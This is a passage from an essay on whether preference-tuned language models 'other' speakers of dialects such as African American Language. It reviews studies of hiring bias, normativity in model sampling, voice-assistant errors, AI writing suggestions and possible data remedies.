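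Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling a tweet as AAL often made the bias worse, so recognition can't be the whole explanation. More likely, models treat a name or a college as a fact about the applicant, but treat dialect partly as a measure of how well the applicant writes. Tuning has trained them not to mark people down for being Black. It has probably not trained them to treat AAL as good English, and raters who reward professional writing may have trained them to treat it as bad English.

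An applicant could then benefit from the name on a cover letter but be penalized for the letter's grammar. Researchers could test this by pairing Black and White names with both dialects in one set of letters.

### The dispute over neutral defaults

Two political camps object to the default, and both have evidence. One says that tuning excludes people who are already marginalised. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), for example, argues that safety-tuned models are biased against local language varieties at every stage, from the filtering of web text to the reward model. The other camp says that tuning imposes progressive norms on everyone, and can cite the survey answers and the hiring tests. Weeber and colleagues also found that one tuned model, Qwen3-8B, rated registered Republicans 0.44 points lower as potential hires on a five-point scale. Their human respondents also preferred candidates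 with no party, but less strongly.

The second complaint became US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said it was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The order covers only the models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor didn't comply and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for shutting the system down.

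The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed rules in December 2025, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to adopt procedures for following them. Axios noted that the rules are closer to ordinary terms for high-risk contracts than the order's title suggests. The word "woke" appears in them only where they cite that title.

According to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Because this rule covers only intentional encoding, it misses defaults that no developer intended, which can come from the slight preferences of thousands of raters. For the same reason, it would not cover the penalty on African American Language (AAL).

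It is also unclear what a neutral default would be. A model that copied the average American's opinions would repeat popular mistakes, and no single answer on abortion can match both parties' views. Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict when the parties disagree about a fact. Neutrality is easier to define in hiring, where two identical CVs should get the same answer. Gao and colleagues therefore reject both the old preference for White names and the newer one for Black names. The newer preference may partly offset discrimination by human employers, but a company that screens applicants with such a model cannot know whether the offset is the right size.

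### How much the two groups overlap

Social standing affects how models treat people even when it doesn't depend on race or gender. Abdullah and Orji found that models penalised Nigerian Pidgin but, in some contexts, reversed the penalty for Nigerian Standard English. Speakers of the two varieties share a country and a race, so the difference probably comes from prestige. In the German landlord test, people rated waiters 0.27 points lower than civil engineers, and five of the six tuned models rated them 0.05 to 0.16 points lower. A landlord might have a financial reason to prefer engineers, but the models didn't similarly mark down trans applicants.

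Weeber and colleagues also used a standard stereotype test in which the text doesn't give enough information to answer the questions. A score of 0 means a model's wrong guesses don't lean towards the stereotype. The tuned version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.0 for race and 1.8 for gender identity, but 14.9 for social class, 17.0 for disability and 27.9 for age. Elle's reward models also did worse on questions about disabled people than about several other groups.

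The overlap is therefore considerable for dialect, class and disability, but small or reversed for race and gender when a prompt makes them explicit. Devout and conservative people are outside the default of many models, though they aren't at the bottom of society. Preference tuning thus only partly reproduces the social hierarchy. Its results resemble the judgments of an educated office worker who has learned not to discriminate by race or gender but still thinks less of people who write "unprofessionally".

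## Where does the comparison fail for a learner with no place in society?

An office worker who thinks less of people with "unprofessional" grammar has a job to keep, colleagues to impress and probably memories of school. A language model has none of these, and it belongs to no group whose standing depends on what it writes. Training adjusted its parameters until it predicted text well and its answers scored well. De Beauvoir, Spivak and Jensen wrote about people, so some of their assumptions may not hold for a statistical learner.

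### Rare isn't the same as deviant

Othering requires an evaluative norm, meaning a view people hold about what ought to happen. A model that has learned word frequencies seems to have only a statistical norm, meaning a pattern of what usually happens. Few people play the bassoon, but nobody thinks there is something wrong with those who do. Similarly, a model might seldom write in a dialect only because the dialect is rare in its training text.

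Preference training can also make rare answers rarer when there is nothing to disapprove of and the answers don't affect anyone's social standing. One example is the colours that models associate with words. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, aligning models with human or AI preferences reduced the variety in these associations.

The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem gave the classic account of the distinction in *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943). For him, an anomaly is just an unusual trait, and it becomes a disorder only if it makes the person's life worse. Someone whose heart lies on the right side, for example, may live to old age without knowing it.

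But Canguilhem also thought that averages often result from evaluative norms. A country's average lifespan, for example, depends partly on how much its people care about keeping each other alive. In a section he added to the book in the 1960s, he made a similar point about language. Seventeenth-century grammarians took the usage of cultivated Parisians as correct French and counted departures from it as mistakes. Most people in France didn't speak that way, so the norm can't have come from what was most common.

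Standard American English is common online for similar reasons. Schools teach it, publishers edit towards it, and some quality filters favour pages that resemble edited text. Even a model that perfectly copied the frequencies in its training text would therefore reflect many people's judgments about good English. This answers part of the objection, but the people who shaped the text made those judgments, not the model.

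Experiments can test whether models also evaluate, and the relevant ones were first done with people. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 online participants about 20 topics, such as how much television people watch. Some estimated the average, others gave the ideal, and others said what was normal.

| Subject | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
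| Sugary drinks a week | 9.67 | 3.52 | 7.30 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |

For 14 of the 20 subjects, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. Books were an exception, since people wished for many more but didn't consider the higher number normal.

In another experiment, people looked at 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar", each with a grade for how well it worked. Those who saw longer tools get the best grades chose a longer stagnar as "normal". Their estimates of the average length did not shift in the same way, so they hadn't simply misremembered the average.

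Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, adapted these experiments for language models. They gave GPT-4 a hundred figures for the hours people spent on an invented hobby, "glubbing", with a grade beside each one, and asked it to pick a sample figure. The figures averaged about 45. When the best grades went to people near the average, GPT-4's picks also averaged 45. When the best grades went to low figures, its picks averaged 36.5, and when they went to high figures, 46.7. GPT-4 still gave the correct average whenever it was asked. Its picks shifted much less upward than downward, which the researchers' theory doesn't explain.

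They then asked about 500 real subjects. For each one, the model gave an average, an ideal and a sample, and the researchers measured how far the sample had moved:

pull towards the ideal = (average − sample) ÷ (average − ideal)

A pull of 0 means that the sample equals the average, and 1 means that it equals the ideal. If we treat people's "normal" as their sample, the answers about television give 0.97 ÷ 1.66, or 0.58. GPT-4's pull was positive for 304 of the 444 subjects that the researchers could use, or 68%, when chance would give 50%. The effect was also present in base models:

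| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Tuning strengthened the tendency in all five, though the figures measure only how often a sample leaned towards the ideal, not how far. Developers had also trained the tuned versions on example conversations, so raters' choices may not explain the increase. In a 2025 summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, the researchers write that models import their ideals from training data "rather than lived experience", but they also list the origin of those ideals as an open question.

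Some of the 68% may reflect a pull towards what is typical rather than what is ideal. A few people presumably tell a great many lies and most tell fewer, so the typical number is below the average, as is the ideal number. A model that gave typical numbers would therefore seem to be pulled towards an ideal even if it had none. The researchers averaged ten answers for each subject, but that helps only if the answers vary as people do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models' answers don't, even when the model can describe the distribution correctly. The glubbing experiment avoids the problem because its figures were spread evenly around their average.

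Sivaprasad and colleagues also conclude that models' ideals differ from people's, because the two sets of pulls were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). But the pull measures how strongly an ideal affects the sample, not what the ideal is. GPT-4's ideal amount of television could match people's even if its answers lean towards that amount more or less than theirs do.

The glubbing result shows that a model can do more than follow frequencies. It doesn't show that models apply an evaluative norm to dialect, which nobody has tested in this way. The preference for familiar text that Zhang and colleagues described falls between the two norms, since raters mark down unusual wording without thinking it incorrect.

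To separate the statistical norm from the evaluative one for dialect, a researcher could compare a stigmatised variety with a prestigious one that is equally rare. Old legal English ("the said tenant shall forthwith vacate") might work, if a base model predicts it no better than Jamaican English. If only frequency matters, an assistant should drop the features of both varieties from its replies and rate both writers alike. If it drops both but rates the Jamaican writer lower, its default voice follows the statistical norm while its ratings also reflect the evaluative one.

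The test also works in reverse, because some stigmatised forms, such as "should of" for "should have", are common online. If a model scored "I should of rung" below a formal phrase that was rarer in its training text, it would be following an evaluative norm rather than frequency.

The evidence so far suggests that rarity may largely explain which variety of English an assistant writes in, but that it poorly explains what models infer about the people who write to them. Assistants drop British spellings with little sign of contempt for the British. But Hofmann and colleagues found that AAL evoked racial stereotypes more strongly than text that was harder to predict.

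### No self to define by contrast

In de Beauvoir's and Said's accounts, men and Europeans learn who they are from the people they exclude. Brons takes Hegel to imply that something like othering happens whenever two "intelligent, interpreting creatures" meet, but it is at least doubtful that a language model is such a creature. A model that completes a sentence about a dialect speaker with "lazy" doesn't come to think of itself as hard-working. Jensen's definition also requires othering to affirm the superiority of the powerful, but the model has no social position to affirm.

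Preference training is closer to a writer crossing out a sentence than to a European describing the Orient. Training on each stored pair makes the assistant more like the winning answer and less like the losing one, so one could say that developers build its character by exclusion. But the same model often wrote both answers, and nothing in the pair connects the losing answer with a group of people.

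The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a way to keep the idea without a self. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she described five forms of oppression. In one of them, cultural imperialism, a dominant group's experience and culture become the norm for everyone. Other groups then suffer two harms that seem contradictory, because the norm makes their own perspective invisible while stereotypes mark them out as Other. The dominant group often doesn't notice, because it takes its own experience for human experience in general. Young stressed that this kind of oppression needs no tyrant or plan, since well-meaning people keep it going through habits, markets, bureaucracies and the media.

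Both harms have parallels in the experiments. GPT-3.5 answered Jamaican users with almost none of the features of Jamaican English, and models attach insulting adjectives to the writers of AAL tweets. Young also thought dominant groups can spread their norms because they have better access to the means of interpretation and communication. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people use is one of those means, and very few people decide how to train it.

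On this view, the party with power is some combination of developers, raters and the institutions that taught them what good writing is. But this is an unusual dominant group. Many of OpenAI's early raters weren't American, and a developer in Seoul could train a model on the same public web text and get the same American default. Most of the people who benefit from that default, because they already write standard American English, had no part in producing it. Young's account allows for this, because she held that for every oppressed group some other group is better off, but not that the second group must have caused the oppression.

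This reply changes the original claim, though. On this view, people and institutions do the othering and the model passes it on, as a dictionary does when its editors label a word "substandard". The dictionary comparison is imperfect because an editor chose that label, whereas probably nobody at a laboratory chose "lazy" to describe AAL speakers. The people whose writing and ratings led to that description could honestly deny believing it. Young's account fits this case better than Jensen's, in which powerful groups do the defining.

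The reply also applies to much besides language models. A word processor that underlines "finna" in red presents one group's English as everyone's, and most people never think about it. Young would probably have accepted that example. But if a spellchecker qualifies, a critic of preference training has to explain what the training adds. One possible answer is that a spellchecker flags only the word, while a language model may also make inferences about the person who wrote it.

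### No group to be loyal to

People favour their own group on very slight grounds. In psychology experiments, they did so after learning only that their group preferred the painter Klee to Kandinsky, or the reverse. A model doesn't belong to any group, so we might expect it to have no such preference.

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) tested 77 models for these biases. An earlier version of the study gives details for 56. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and software classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the ratio of the odds for the two openings, so a value of 1 means no difference.

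| Source of the sentences | Odds of a positive sentence, "we" relative to "they" | Odds of a negative sentence, "they" relative to "we" |
|---|---|---|
| Models, pooled | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Web text written by people | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Older models before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.82 |
| The same models afterward | 4.61 | 6.50 |

Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the web text. The gaps were generally smaller in tuned models. When Hu and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models of the same size, the tuned ones were significantly less hostile to "them" but not significantly less favourable to "us". These tuned models had learned from example instructions rather than raters' choices, so the comparison gives little information about preference tuning.

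*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports similar patterns in Chinese, where tuning often reduced the gap in sentiment but had less effect on the gap in toxicity. Written Chinese has a default word for "they" and a feminine one, which are pronounced the same. In several models the feminine word led to more toxic sentences. This result is closer to de Beauvoir's point about the marked and the unmarked than to group loyalty, since both words mean "they".

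This is probably not loyalty, because the "we" in these sentences has no fixed membership. One of the examples from Hu and colleagues is about talented young people on their way up, and another is an apology, apparently from a company, for being unable to change its terms. On the web, "we" is often an organisation describing itself, and organisations seldom criticise themselves. After training on Republicans' tweets, a small GPT-2 model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America". Training on Democrats' tweets also strengthened both biases, so the side the model favoured depended on its training text. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, thinks the models probably learned the prejudice from their training data.

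Models that interact can form norms of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), copies of one Llama 3 model played a naming game. In each round, two copies each used the history of earlier rounds to choose a name from a short list, and their payoff depended on whether they matched. Whole populations settled on a single name. The paper reports that M beat Q in all 40 runs and Alice beat Bob in all 40. It also reports F's 24 wins out of 40 against J as a collective bias, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

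The game shows that a norm can arise among models without any of them being in charge. It doesn't show othering, because no group was outside the convention. When one copy chose Bob and its partner chose Alice, both did badly in that round.

A combined experiment could test for loyalty directly. Two populations of copies would first settle on different names. Each copy would then divide some points between a copy from its own population and a copy from the other. No further rounds would follow, so it would gain nothing by rewarding a good partner. If the copies favoured their own population, the result would resemble the one with Klee and Kandinsky.

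Even a clear negative result would do limited damage to the comparison. It would show that models are less like people in general, but it wouldn't rule out othering, because people can other a group without being loyal to its rivals. A woman who believes that women make poor engineers isn't being loyal to men, and none of the six conditions requires loyalty.

### Nothing to defend

People who benefit from a hierarchy have reasons to keep it. An employer may gain from paying a despised group less, and someone near the bottom may value having somebody beneath them. A language model has no such reasons, because it loses nothing if developers change its training data so that it stops marking down AAL.

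Hu and colleagues showed that a bias of this kind can depend directly on data. They removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the partisan tweets, then trained GPT-2 on the rest. Its biases were about as small as before the partisan training, or smaller. Removing only half of those sentences made little difference. Models' hiring decisions also changed quickly. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, no model released after 2023 favoured White-sounding names.

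Some learned preferences are harder to shift. Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept differences inherited from their base models through a lot of further training. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that models leaned towards an ideal even when explicitly told not to. But a preference can persist without the model having any interest in keeping it. A social hierarchy, by contrast, lasts partly because people notice attempts to change it and act to stop them.

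The better reply to this objection is that the people around the model have reasons to keep its default voice. New preference data cost money, some businesses want "professional" English from their chatbots, and political campaigners on both sides watch for changes to the default. Developers kept using C4's blocklist after Dodge and colleagues had published what it removed. Some of this is probably inertia, since newer pipelines have dropped word lists with little resistance.

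Retraining is also easy only for whoever controls the model. De Beauvoir thought that women remained the Other because they lacked the concrete means to reverse the definition. A customer who writes in AAL likewise has no means of adjusting Rufus. Amazon could fix the problem in a few weeks if it wanted to, which makes the customer's dependence on Amazon more obvious. The objection still identifies a real difference, because no government could abolish a class system by changing a dataset. But even if the penalty is easy to remove, it can last as long as the few people at Amazon who could remove it have other priorities.

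### What the rival descriptions predict

Many researchers describe the same results without using the concept of othering. Four alternatives come up often enough to compare.

The simplest case is sampling bias, where the training text or the raters don't represent the people who will use the model. Standard language ideology adds the judgment that one variety of a language is correct. No particular person has to hold this belief. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) treat ideologies as collective and "depersonalized" interpretations that people use to judge and justify what they and others do.

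Misrecognition is a concept from political philosophy with two main versions. Charles Taylor argues that people suffer real damage when others reflect back a demeaning picture of them. Nancy Fraser locates the wrong in institutions whose cultural values keep some people from taking part in social life as equals. Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower. Miranda Fricker made the term standard in 2007, and in the best-known kind she describes, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice.

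These descriptions overlap, and several can be true of one model. They differ in what they lead us to expect:

| Description | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | An equally rare prestigious variety does just as badly, and enough representative data removes the gap |
| Standard language ideology | Dialect-speaking raters still prefer standard English for serious tasks |
| Misrecognition | Users lose self-respect or equal standing even when every answer is correct |
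| Epistemic injustice | The model gives the same factual claim less credit when it comes in dialect |
| Othering | The model also reduces people who write standard English, such as gay men, to their difference |

Sampling bias explains simple failures of understanding well, such as when a model was trained on too little Indian English to follow a word game. It also fits GPT-3.5's tendency to keep more features of varieties from more populous countries. It does not easily explain results in which unpredictable text did better than AAL. A useful experiment would replace all of a developer's raters with dialect speakers. The preference for standard English should disappear if the original raters were simply unrepresentative, but much of it should remain if the new raters had learned the same belief about correctness at school. The study in which African American users preferred standard replies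 is weak evidence that much of the preference would remain, because those users may have had other reasons.

Standard language ideology also predicts that models are affected by what texts say about a dialect, not only by how much text is written in it. Suppose a developer removed pages that call AAL wrong or lazy but kept the amount of AAL the same. If models learn the ideology from such pages, the penalty on AAL should shrink, whereas sampling bias gives no reason to expect a change.

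Those pages are hard to find. Milano and colleagues sorted 1,524 sentences from Luxembourgish news comments by the language ideology they expressed, such as a fear that the language is dying. The two expert annotators chose the same label 78% of the time before discussing their disagreements. In the main comparison of models, GPT-5 matched the final labels best, scoring about 0.60 out of 1. A filter that accurate would miss many hostile pages and remove some harmless ones, though plain statements that a dialect is bad English may be easier to recognise than the categories used for Luxembourg.

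A simple test for epistemic injustice is still missing. A user could correct an assistant about something it can't check, such as whether a landlord changed the locks on Monday or Tuesday, once in AAL and once in standard English. Researchers would count how often the assistant accepts the correction in each dialect. The court experiments by Hofmann and colleagues come close, since dialect changed the verdict, but the defendants' tweets weren't testimony about the crime, so the experiments didn't test whether the models accept a speaker's claims.

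A model's output alone can't show whether someone has been misrecognized. Taylor's version requires evidence about how users see themselves, and Fraser's requires evidence about what they can no longer do on equal terms. Someone who laughs off a condescending reply has suffered little on Taylor's account, but Fraser would still see a wrong if that person gave up on a service that everyone else uses.

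None of the five led anyone to expect that hiring models would favour Black candidates over White ones. Sampling bias can explain this afterward if safety training contains more examples that support racial equality than examples about disability, as Wang and colleagues found in one dataset. But sampling bias could have explained the opposite result just as easily, so it deserves less credit than if it had predicted this one.

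Sampling bias and standard language ideology together explain most of the results on dialect, and neither explanation requires the model to have a self, a group or anything to defend. But they don't explain why a gay man's holiday plans turn into a conversation about a disapproving aunt when a straight man's don't, since both men write standard English. The idea of othering helps explain that difference.

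## What does the default do to the people who use it?

Worse answers are the most obvious effect on people outside a default. Jensen's definition of othering also covers how people come to see themselves, which only users can report. Much of the research based on users' own accounts concerns voice assistants, which were mishearing African Americans years before chatbots became popular. Speech recognition software learns mainly from transcribed recordings, without raters choosing between answers. These studies therefore show how people react when a machine's default doesn't fit them, but they can't show that preference tuning is the cause.

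### When a voice assistant gets it wrong

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a video diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed how they talked to get better results. One man said he didn't "use slang words like my regular talk". Twenty said having to do this bothered them, and five said it made them self-conscious. Another participant said that companies design voice technology for "the standard middle-aged white American" and that he isn't one.

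The researchers conclude that African Americans feel "othered" by these errors, but their figures are more mixed. Only six of the 30 participants said that their race came to mind when an error happened. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, but eight strongly disagreed. The researchers chose participants who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so the study can't show how common these reactions are.

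Some of the changes may have had little to do with dialect. The same man said that it helped to "talk real clear", and Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which people lengthened their vowels after an assistant misheard them. Lengthening vowels in this way isn't a feature of any regional dialect. White users probably do this too, but the study included none for comparison. Other changes do sound like code-switching, which means moving between language varieties to suit an audience. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information made the comparison themselves.

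An experiment gives better evidence that errors affect Black and white users differently. For *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans to try out what was presented as a new voice assistant over Zoom. The participants made 14 requests, and a researcher played prepared answers in a synthetic voice. Half the participants got five wrong answers and the other half got one, regardless of how they spoke. When someone asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, for example, the error-prone version played "Hello" by Adele.

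When the assistant made five errors, Black participants were more self-conscious than those who had met only one. They also reported fewer positive feelings, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of the groups they belonged to. On average they rated the assistant 4.46, compared with 5.30 after one error. White participants' ratings did not differ significantly (5.06 and 4.77). Of the other measures, only their self-esteem seemed to fall, and it fell less than Black participants' did. Wenzel and colleagues think that being misunderstood reminds Black users of stereotypes about how Black people talk, whereas white users can blame a bad product.

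This is the best evidence for the sixth condition, effects on those defined. It also suggests that equal error rates might not be enough, because the same five errors harmed one group more than the other. But each of the four groups had only about 27 people, and the researchers measured their feelings immediately afterward. The effects might fade within the hour, or build up over years of daily use. Wenzel and colleagues expect them to be worse for disabled Black users who depend on speech recognition, but they didn't test this.

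Who gets the blame probably matters too. Most people in the diary study blamed the technology, but five of the 30 blamed how they had spoken. One repair that Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) propose in *Designing for Harm Reduction* is for the assistant to direct blame away from the user.

Writing software can have similar effects. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. The software failed to recognise names and expressions common among Black Americans. Participants described its corrections as hurtful and alienating, and said the software "wasn't built for us". Yet many also valued its help in sounding more professional. Ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree, and the lead researcher recruited partly through his own social networks, so people with less use for professional English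 might have liked the software less.

### Why AAL speakers marked down a chatbot that used AAL

A chatbot that writes in African American Language (AAL) might appeal to any users put off by standard English. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 ready-made conversations in which the chatbot played roles such as a doctor or a teacher. Three language models each rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy AAL, producing nine versions to compare with one in standard English. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAL and used it frequently rated the results.

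The standard English version of the chatbot scored best on every quality, including warmth and how well it seemed to understand the user. Its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting its role. Versions with heavier dialect tended to score worse.

There are at least three ways to read this, one of which is that the students disliked the imitation. Raters were most offended by the heavy versions, which used more than three respellings per reply to suggest pronunciation. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters said most of them sounded like a young man. Participants in Basoah and colleagues' study were also uncomfortable when software tried to write AAL, because they felt it was making assumptions about them. However, light and medium AAL was about as inoffensive as standard English and still scored lower, so offence can't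 explain the whole gap.

The students may instead have thought that AAL didn't suit the job. The large gaps in trust and role fit match this explanation well. Finch and colleagues could check it with the ratings they already have, because a fifth of the conversations were with a companion and the rest were with people like doctors and shop staff. If the role is what matters, the gap should be smaller for the companion.

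The third reading is that the students had absorbed the stigma attached to AAL. A second experiment counts against a simple version of this. Eight AAL speakers, some from the first group, rated spoken versions of the conversations. They preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and liked it best when it used standard English wording. People ashamed of sounding Black would be unlikely to choose that voice. But they could still have learned at school that AAL grammar is wrong in writing, which would fit both results.

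The design also made AAL look out of place. Only the chatbot's lines were rewritten, so the user in each conversation used standard English and got replies in AAL. Raters saw a doctor use AAL with a patient who didn't, which many people would find odd at a real appointment. The study is therefore weak evidence about dialect mirroring, where the user writes in AAL first. Poor imitation combined with unsuitable roles seems the most likely explanation for the ratings, but they don't rule out stigma.

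An agent's dialect may affect how much users like it without making much difference to whether they rely on it. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) tested the hypothesis that people rely more on an AI agent that uses their own group's variety of English. AAL speakers instead relied more on the agent that used standard English, though the effect was very small (effect size 0.12). Speakers of queer slang showed no significant difference.

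### Do people start to write like the assistant?

An assistant can also affect how its users write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 60 Indians and 58 Americans four short writing tasks in English. Participants wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then asked a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The rest wrote without suggestions.

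The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants mostly ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who had suggestions, which is almost the same share. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity suggested. Three chose sushi, which nobody had chosen without suggestions, but that is too few to mean much.

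The suggestions changed participants' wording more than their topics. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but accepted phrases about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any festival. On average, suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

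To measure the change, the researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared Indian and American essays on the same subject. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country:

| Essays | Correct guesses without suggestions | Correct guesses with suggestions |
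|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Email to a boss only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The email result is striking because the task doesn't ask for anything Indian or American. When people wrote with suggestions, the program did little better than guessing "Indian" every time, which would have been right for 55% of the emails. But there were only 65 of these emails, so the program's exact accuracy is uncertain. The statistical tests of similarity also look stronger than they should, because they treat 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations when only 118 people wrote them.

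It is less clear that the suggestions made Indians write like Americans in particular. The two groups' essays became more alike when only the Indians had suggestions (effect size 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, when only the Americans had them (0.12). Agarwal and colleagues take the difference as evidence of a pull towards Western style. But the Indians also used more of the suggested text, so their writing would probably have changed more whatever style the suggestions were in. A third group, with suggestions from a model told to write Indian English, would help separate these explanations.

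Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, and the Indians finished in 35% less time. But the Indians gained less speed than the other group from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their essays.

### Could the default narrow itself?

These findings raise the possibility of a loop in which an assistant's style spreads until it narrows the next assistant's default. The loop would require several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

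1. The assistant favours one kind of English. Researchers have measured this many times.
2. People who write with it adopt some of its wording. Agarwal and colleagues measured this, but only while the suggestions were on the screen.
3. The wording spreads through published text. Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words of online news from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT. But this is one phrase, and people picked it out because they had noticed it everywhere.
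4. Developers train new models on that text. This is very likely, since they keep collecting web pages, and at least one popular quality filter favours text that sounds like an assistant. The amount is uncertain.
5. Raters come to prefer the style because they see it so often. Raters do tend to prefer predictable wording, but it is conjecture that reading chatbots' answers changes what they find predictable. Reward models could have a similar effect without any change in raters, since those tested by Mire and colleagues already favoured standard English over rule-made AAL.
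6. The next assistant has a narrower default. For dialect, this is also conjecture.

Even if every step happens, the loop need not keep amplifying a common style until rarer ones disappear. In an invented example, people use a common style 90% of the time and a rarer one 10%, and tuning squares these shares and rescales them to total 100%. The first assistant then uses the common style 98.8% of the time. If a fifth of the next model's training text comes from that assistant and people write the rest as before, the common style's share of the training text rises from 90% to 91.8%. The next tuned assistant uses it 99.2% of the time. Further rounds change almost nothing, because people's writing keeps supplying the rarer style.

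The outcome is different if people's unaided writing changes too. If it moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's style in each round, people use the rarer style only about 5% of the time after seven rounds, and that share keeps falling. The most important unknown is therefore whether people keep the assistant's habits after they stop using it, which is part of step 2. Researchers could test this by giving one group of writers an assistant for a few months and another group none, then asking both to write without help.

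People can also turn against a style once they recognise it. "Delve into" became slightly less common in 2024, the year "delve" became a joke. The drop could be a coincidence or the result of a change in the models, but writers who avoid sounding like ChatGPT would weaken the loop.

### How people respond

People who already wrote in a style now associated with chatbots can be suspected of using one. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and the post got over 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, before chatbots existed, and several said that teachers in Western countries already suspected foreign students of cheating. These replies can't show how often this happens. But if they are right, Nigerian writers can lose out either way, since some readers consider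 informal Nigerian English incorrect and others now think formal Nigerian English was written by a chatbot.

The replies resemble what Jensen calls refusal, one of the two responses to othering that he found among young men in Denmark. Refusal often means claiming to be normal, as Tahir did about housework, but it can also mean turning the description back on the person who made it. One young man, AbdiRahmane, pretended to be a talk-show host and gave Jensen five seconds to say something about "these young people". Jensen, who had come to describe them, struggled to answer. Uju Anya did the same to Graham by replying that his post revealed "his assumption that everyone shares his linguistic limitations".

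In the other response, which Jensen calls capitalization, people take up the image that others have of them and try to profit from it. One young man's username was "8210-cent", after the rapper 50 Cent and the postcode of a stigmatised part of Aarhus. Little in the research on AI users fits this. Basoah and colleagues mention Latimer.AI, a commercial model known as "The Black ChatGPT", which is marketed as serving Black and brown users. But its marketing doesn't draw on an insulting image of them, so it only loosely resembles capitalization.

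Most people in these studies changed how they spoke, did the task by hand or used the software to sound professional at work. They didn't necessarily accept the machine's standard as the right one. A young woman from Baltimore in the diary study objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am" for the technology. She also offered to give the companies recordings of her voice to show them that not everyone can "speak robotically to a piece of technology".

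## What changes to the data would help, and at what cost?

The most obvious remedy is to collect more language from the people the default leaves out, as the young woman from Baltimore proposed when she offered companies recordings of her voice. Developers can also act later, when they combine raters' judgments, train the reward model, choose the pairs for preference tuning or decide who controls the finished assistant.

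### More text and more raters

Grieve and colleagues want developers to decide in advance how much training text should come from each dialect, register and period. A model trained this way should interpret more users' language correctly. Their argument rests on sociolinguistic theory and a comparison of two hypothetical models, so it doesn't establish how much text would be enough.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, continued training three small open models on a modest amount of text, about 20 million words and pieces of words, from 18 varieties of English, including those of Nigeria, India and Jamaica. Afterward the models still wrote almost no dialect, so adding text from a group evidently doesn't always change a model's default. The models' scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, fell by 6 to 12 points, and later training recovered only part of the loss. The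 texts were mostly formal, and a broader collection might have lowered the scores less.

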